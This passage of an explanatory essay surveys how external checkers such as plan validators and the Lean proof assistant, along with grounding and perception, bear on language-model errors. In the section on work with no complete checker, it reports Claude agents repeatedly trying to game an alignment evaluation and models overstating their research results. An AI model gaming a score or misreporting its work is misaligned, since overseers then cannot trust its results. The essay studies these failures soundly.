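Outside tools don't always improve an answer. Tie and colleagues found that CRITIC, which uses such tools to criticise and revise answers, scored 77.5 percent on school mathematics, while the models' ordinary answers scored 86.5 percent. The model still has to decide what to ask the tool and how to use the result.

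### A language model with a plan validator

Subbarao Kambhampati's proposal, called LLM-Modulo, makes the program's verdict binding, because no plan reaches the user until it has passed the essential checks. For a puzzle about stacking blocks, the system works as follows:

1. The model reads the starting position and the goal, and proposes a list of moves.
2. Software, often with the model's help, converts the list into the formal language that the checker uses.
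3. A validator called VAL follows the moves one at a time. It tests whether each is allowed (a robot can't pick up a block with another on top of it, for example) and whether the last one reaches the goal.
4. If the plan fails, the software sends the model an objection, which can be anything from "try again" to a list of every fault.
5. The model proposes another plan, and the cycle repeats until a plan passes or the system reaches its limit.

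Kambhampati and colleagues report that feedback from a program that checks plans raised GPT-4's success rate on block-stacking problems from about a third to 82 percent within 15 rounds. On delivery problems, the rate rose to 70 percent.

VAL needs only the rules and the goal to check a plan, so unlike the answer key in the early self-correction experiments, it works for new problems whose solutions nobody knows.

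A harder version of the block puzzle used misleading names for the objects and actions. The logic was the same, so VAL worked as well as before, but the success rate was only about 10 percent because the model rarely proposed a workable plan. In the other cases, the system returned no plan instead of a wrong one. A sound validator can therefore turn false answers into abstentions without relying on the model to detect its own guesses.

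The researchers also tried travel planning, with separate programs checking things such as the budget and the variety of attractions. The best earlier method had succeeded only 0.7 percent of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The new system succeeded about six times as often, still only around 4 percent of the time.

These results are from 2023 and 2024, and reasoning models have since solved nearly all of the ordinary block puzzles without a validator. VAL still adds a guarantee for each plan it approves. That guarantee depends on the rules being right, so human experts have to check them for each new kind of problem. Users may also have to fill in details they left out of their request. If a traveller forgets to mention a wheelchair, a plan that involves stairs could pass every check.

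### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can have a computer check a whole proof by writing it in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. A core program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or results already proved, and rejects the proof if one doesn't. Ordinary proofs skip steps that experts find obvious, but in Lean somebody has to fill them all in, which used to make the work extremely slow.

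Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Several mathematicians examined it for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it, partly with Richard Taylor's help.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. They worked largely on their own, though a researcher occasionally told them what to do next. They made little progress until they had a shared plan of which theorems depended on which. The finished proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

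An argument this long would be very unlikely to be correct without a check at every stage. If each of the 29,500 intermediate theorems had a 99.9 percent chance of being right, and the errors were unrelated, the chance that all of them were right would be $0.999^{29{,}500}$, or less than one in a trillion. Lean rejected faulty proofs, so the agents could make any number of mistakes and try again. The model still had to supply the ideas and find proofs that passed, but Lean's error messages helped the agents repair their attempts.

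The start-up Axiom Math carried out a similarly large project, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. It used AI agents to convert the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra, geometry and number theory, into some 16 million lines of Lean. The company's staff imposed a loose hierarchy, within which the agents found their own tasks and worked in parallel. The agents had to keep the connections between results intact, because many results in the Stacks Project build on earlier ones.

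These systems can work from an ordinary paper. Scientific American reports that the company Math, Inc. gave its system only a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and the system turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean. The system has also corrected minor errors in papers. But in many areas of mathematics, Lean still lacks the definitions and basic results that such a project needs.

Proof checkers are programs too, and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof of the theorem that the proof checker Lean marked as correct. The proof used a function that extracts part of a text. If someone asked for a character at an impossibly distant position, Lean's logical definition of the function returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The security company used both results to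 "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction like this, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

This bug was outside the kernel. The false proof used a feature that assumes Lean's compiler is correct, and Lean lists that assumption as an extra axiom if someone checks what the proof depends on. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms, so it doesn't rely on that feature. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a separate bug in the kernel, which briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, in the summer of 2026.

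Trail of Bits recommends developing alternative kernels. Two kernels written separately are less likely to contain the same bug, so a false proof that gets past one may fail the other.

### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel can certify only the formal statement, not whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. Suppose someone types Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean but requires $n$ to be greater than 2 and less than 3. No whole number meets that condition, so there are no cases to check and the statement is trivially true. Lean would correctly accept a short proof of it, but the proof would have no bearing on Fermat's problem.

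The mathematician John Baez describes how Harmonic's system Aristotle solved several open problems posed by Paul Erdős. For problem 480, however, it found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formal version of the question. The proof was valid, but it didn't answer what Erdős had asked.

The risk is greater if a model also writes the formal statement. Researchers give Axiom Math's system, AxiomProver, a problem in ordinary language, and it translates the problem into Lean and then proves the translation (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). Lean checks the proof, but someone who understands both versions of the problem has to check that they match.

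For a well-known theorem, checking that the formal statement is the intended one is much easier than checking the proof. Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matches the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. To trust the result, a reader needs to understand that short statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms behind it, but doesn't need to read all 13 million lines. The work is divided the same way in Lean's public benchmark, where new problem statements go through a careful review and software verifies the solutions automatically.

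More advanced theorems are harder to check this way. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated with little more than whole numbers, addition and powers, but a result in the Stacks Project may rest on a long chain of definitions, and an error in any of them could change what the result means.

### Work with no complete checker

Tests and scores, like formal statements, can fail to capture what people want. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. The score ran from 0, if the stronger model did no better than its teacher, to 1, if it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the Claude agents reached 0.97 in five more days. But the score was an imperfect measure of what Anthropic wanted. When Anthropic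 applied the best method to one of its production models, the improvement was not statistically significant. The agents had also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation.

Models do worse when they also have to judge whether their own research has succeeded. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had never seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but their best efforts achieved only 15 percent of the human technique's improvement. The models overstated these results in their reports.

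These experiments produced numbers, so the models had some outside feedback. But no program could decide whether an experiment was fair, whether the gain was large enough to matter or whether the report described it honestly. Unlike a false lemma, which Lean rejects at once, an exaggerated conclusion can stay in a report until somebody compares it with the data.

Another study gave agents six days and a budget of $3,000 to work on questions from two unpublished research papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts this work with the narrow, easily verified tasks on which agents have made progress. The original authors reviewed both results and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents had used AI reviewers, which found many of the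 problems that the authors later raised. But the agents largely failed to fix those problems, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer.

Two papers are a small sample, but ordinary office work also seems difficult for models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

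A program can check details in many everyday claims. It can add up a bill, convert units, test whether a link works or search a document for an exact quotation. It can confirm that 14 March 1931 was a Saturday, but it can't calculate whether Hedda Varnholt was born that day. It needs a record for that, and somebody has to judge whether the record is reliable and refers to the right person.

Proof checkers can't check most claims about history, news, health or other people either. A program can check a drug dose against a table of limits, but the table may leave out symptoms and circumstances that help determine whether the drug suits a particular patient. Other claims, such as that a summary is fair or a legal argument is persuasive, have no definite standard to check against. A programmer could write a rule that rejects Varnholt's night on the riverbed because people can't breathe under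 water, but would first have to think of that particular absurdity.

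## Would seeing and acting in the world supply common sense?

People don't need a written rule to reject the story of Hedda Varnholt's night on the riverbed, because anyone who has swallowed water while swimming knows roughly what would happen. Some researchers think a machine needs this kind of experience too. They use "grounding" to mean connecting words to perception and action, which is a stronger sense than connecting them to a retrieved document, since the document is just more text.

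### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the difficulty in 1990 in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition consists of more words they don't know, so they never learn what the words refer to. Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean something to the program itself, and not only to the people who read them. He proposed connecting them to sensory representations of things.

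Only some words need a direct connection to the world. Harnad estimates in *Vector Grounding?* (2023) that about 1,000 would be enough to define all the other words in a dictionary. A word like "apple" is one of these if the speaker can recognise and handle apples. People blind from birth can learn about colour from what others tell them because they have enough other words connected to their own experience. Harnad thinks a chatbot has no such words. His later discussion of ChatGPT, *Language Writ Large* (2024), therefore distinguishes a machine that can converse like a person from one that can also act like a person in the physical world. He would be ready to believe that the second kind understands what it says.

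Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a similar argument about language models. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail when a castaway asks something like how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never come across a coconut.

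Only the quality of the octopus's advice bears on hallucination, not whether the octopus means anything by its messages. The prediction that its advice would be bad has held up poorly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models often give plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult. But a plausible design may still collapse, and only the castaway can build it to find out.

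### What text carries about the world

Some philosophers hold that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Part of knowing what "only child" means is knowing that an only child has no brothers or sisters. A system that has learned only such relations could therefore catch the contradiction about Varnholt's younger brother. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, and nothing inside a network shows whether it fits our world. Similarly, the 365 possible birthdays are equally coherent, so coherence can't show which one is correct.

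Text also carries information about the world because the people who wrote it live there. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which GPT-3, given the numerical codes for a few colours, produced good codes for others. In another, researchers used language models' internal representations of cities to predict the cities' coordinates better than chance. A model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board.

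This kind of knowledge can help to catch errors. If Varnholt walked from Graz to Vienna in one morning in the biography, a model with even a rough map of Austria could reject it. But no general pattern in text would reveal her birthday. The resemblance also doesn't settle the question of meaning, because almost any two sets of things can be matched up in some way.

Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore add two conditions. First, a causal chain, which can be long, must connect the representation to the thing it represents. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because their information comes, through others, from people who have. A language model gets its information from people in the same way. Second, the system must have learned to use the representation because it carries information about that thing. They argue that reinforcement learning from human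 feedback can achieve this when it rewards a model for true answers. The model then has the function of describing the world correctly, and a false answer is a failure to do so.

This is a theory of meaning, and it offers little help with catching errors. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that a system's accuracy is irrelevant to whether it is grounded. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, and on this theory their alarm still represents a predator. Likewise, "14 March" can be a meaningful claim about Varnholt and still be wrong. Feedback on whether its answers are true may improve a model's accuracy, but only if the people giving the feedback can tell.

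Harnad replied that no amount of feedback gives a chatbot the ability to recognise and handle an apple. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the connection that matters is the one between representations and things, but considers the problem unsolved.

Whether seeing and acting would supply common sense may matter little for accuracy, as an exchange on Harnad's blog shows. *What Xenophanes told Xenocrates* describes working with a language model as a collaboration between a "grounded" user and an "ungrounded" system, in which the user points out contradictions. On the same page, however, Claude, which is ungrounded by Harnad's standard, corrects him. He had asked about a student protest in Montreal in the 1960s, when a computer went out of a window, which he remembered as a demonstration against the Vietnam War. Claude searched the web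 and replied that he seemed to have merged two events, because the Montreal protest of 1969 was mainly about racism.

### Describing things that aren't in the picture

Many current models accept pictures as well as text. Typically, software divides the picture into small patches and converts each one into a list of numbers, which the model processes together with the words of the question. The answer then depends on both the picture and what the model has learned about language. If captions of kitchens usually mention a kettle, the model may describe a kettle in a photograph that doesn't contain one. Researchers call this object hallucination. Like the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it results from a strong association.

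Such habits also make models look better at reading pictures than they are. A model asked about the colour of a banana can answer "yellow" without using the photograph. *HumanSightBench* (2026) notes that models can partly solve some questions in other tests this way. The researchers designed its own 2,876 questions to be easy for ordinary people and hard to answer from text or general knowledge alone. The questions cover seven kinds of visual task, from reading text to tracking objects, and models showed consistent weaknesses on them.

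Inventing things may be a fairly small part of the problem. *StateSight* (2026) tested whether models could work out spatial arrangements from images, and sorted their errors by type. The most common errors were misreading the image or reconstructing it wrongly, followed by errors in reasoning. Only a few answers contained invented visual facts. However, the answers were numbers or the names of faces, so models had less opportunity to invent objects than they would have had when describing an image.

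*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much wider gap between models and people. It used 85 visual puzzles, five each of 17 kinds, such as counting the separate regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 puzzles, or 10.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Newer models may do better. The puzzles target a particular weakness, so the scores can't be used to estimate how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph.

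### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google researchers tested more everyday abilities with *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions that people can answer with common sense or ordinary perception. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another, from Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and some use only text.

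The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and close variants, the same models averaged 85.8 percent, with scores from 80.5 to 92.4. All five scored 100 percent when success in any of several attempts counted. They seem to have the necessary abilities but don't apply them reliably.

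Comparing repeated answers could expose some of these mistakes, but not a picture that the model misreads in the same way every time.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning also helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. This may be because the model's first reading of the picture leaves out a detail, and further reasoning works from that reading without recovering it.

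The 73 percent figure warrants some caution because it depends partly on how many of the questions involve pictures. The exam also concentrates on known weaknesses, because the researchers built the groups from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. Only 16 of the 544 questions are in the category for common sense about the physical world, such as gravity and the fact that hidden objects still exist. Google says leading models have made significant progress on the exam in six months.

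Even so, the result is some evidence against the idea that perception would supply what language models lack, because most of the easy questions that the best models still get wrong involve pictures. If the models' main problem were a lack of common sense that only perception can provide, adding pictures should have made them more reliable.

### Learning to predict what happens next

A system can take in pictures without learning how the world behaves. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has long argued that machines should learn common sense much as infants do, by watching the world and predicting what comes next. He thinks language models can't get it from text alone, and he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

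*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a version that Meta trained on video. The training works roughly like this:

1. Software hides parts of a video clip.
2. A neural network converts the visible parts into lists of numbers that summarise them.
3. A second network predicts the summary of the hidden parts.
4. Training adjusts the networks to bring the prediction closer to the actual summary.

The system predicts a summary instead of the exact picture so that it can ignore details nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. Training compares its predictions with a recording of the world, so no person has to label the errors.

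Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the model recognised the movement in a clip 77.3 percent of the time on a standard test. On a kitchen-video test of whether its five best guesses included the next action, it scored 39.7 percent.

The researchers then trained it further on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the results of a robot's actions. A robot arm can use these predictions to choose the action whose expected result is closest to a goal. The system could pick up and move objects in new surroundings, without training for those particular tasks, when people gave it intermediate goals.

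A model like this is closer to the "world model" that Gary Marcus says language models lack. In principle, it could check a story by flagging events that it rates as very unlikely. But nobody tested V-JEPA 2 as a check on written claims. On the kitchen videos, its five best guesses usually missed what the cook did next, which suggests that it would often flag ordinary events as errors.

V-JEPA 2 can also supply information to a language model that answers questions about a video, but in that role it doesn't check the answers. Its predictions depend on what its summaries contain. If a summary leaves out whether a cup is full, the system can't take that into account when it plans to tip the cup over.

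### Language models that control robots

A robot body doesn't by itself connect a language model to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of SayCan, a 2022 system. A language model broke an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and other software moved the robot. The language model's training didn't depend on whether the robot found an apple, so the model couldn't learn from the robot's failures.

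Newer systems join the parts more closely. In a 2026 essay on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the two philosophers cite Google's Gemini Robotics and the company Physical Intelligence's models as examples. Developers train these models on images, language and records of the robot's own position and movements. Some of the models' internal activity develops because it helps the robot act successfully, which makes these systems better candidates for grounding in the stronger sense.

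General language models have also begun to control robots. Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5.2 controlled physical robots as they solved a puzzle cube, unscrewed a bottle cap and drew a picture of a robot. Anthropic says the model has improved substantially even on robot tasks it was never explicitly trained for. In Anthropic's results on RoboDojo, a test in which a model uses camera images to control a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 beat the other leading general models tested in the same setup and most systems built specifically for robots.

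This is good evidence against the view that a machine needs a separate model of the physical world, learned mainly from video or action, before it can do useful physical work. It doesn't show that text alone is enough, since Fable 5.2 also works with images, and some specialised systems still did better. The examples with physical robots were also selected, so they don't show how often the model fails.

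A model controlling a robot gets feedback that it doesn't get when it answers a question about a photograph. If the gripper misses the bottle cap, the next camera image shows the cap still in place, and the model can try again. Humanity's First Exam allows only one reply to each question and gives the model no result to compare it against. A model could therefore misread single pictures fairly often and still complete many physical tasks, as long as it can see the effects of its mistakes and correct them.

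But the camera that tests the robot's actions can't test everything the model says. Seeing the cap come off wouldn't correct a false statement about who invented the bottle. Visible evidence isn't always enough either. The patients who said they had raised a paralysed arm could have looked at it, and many still gave the wrong answer.

A model can't observe Varnholt's birth, but it could read a photograph of the parish register. Even if it misread the handwriting, perhaps taking 9 November for 4 November, the entry would still cast doubt on the invented date of 14 March. The check would fail if the model, having already written 14 March, let that date influence how it read the entry, because the misreading would then agree with the original mistake.
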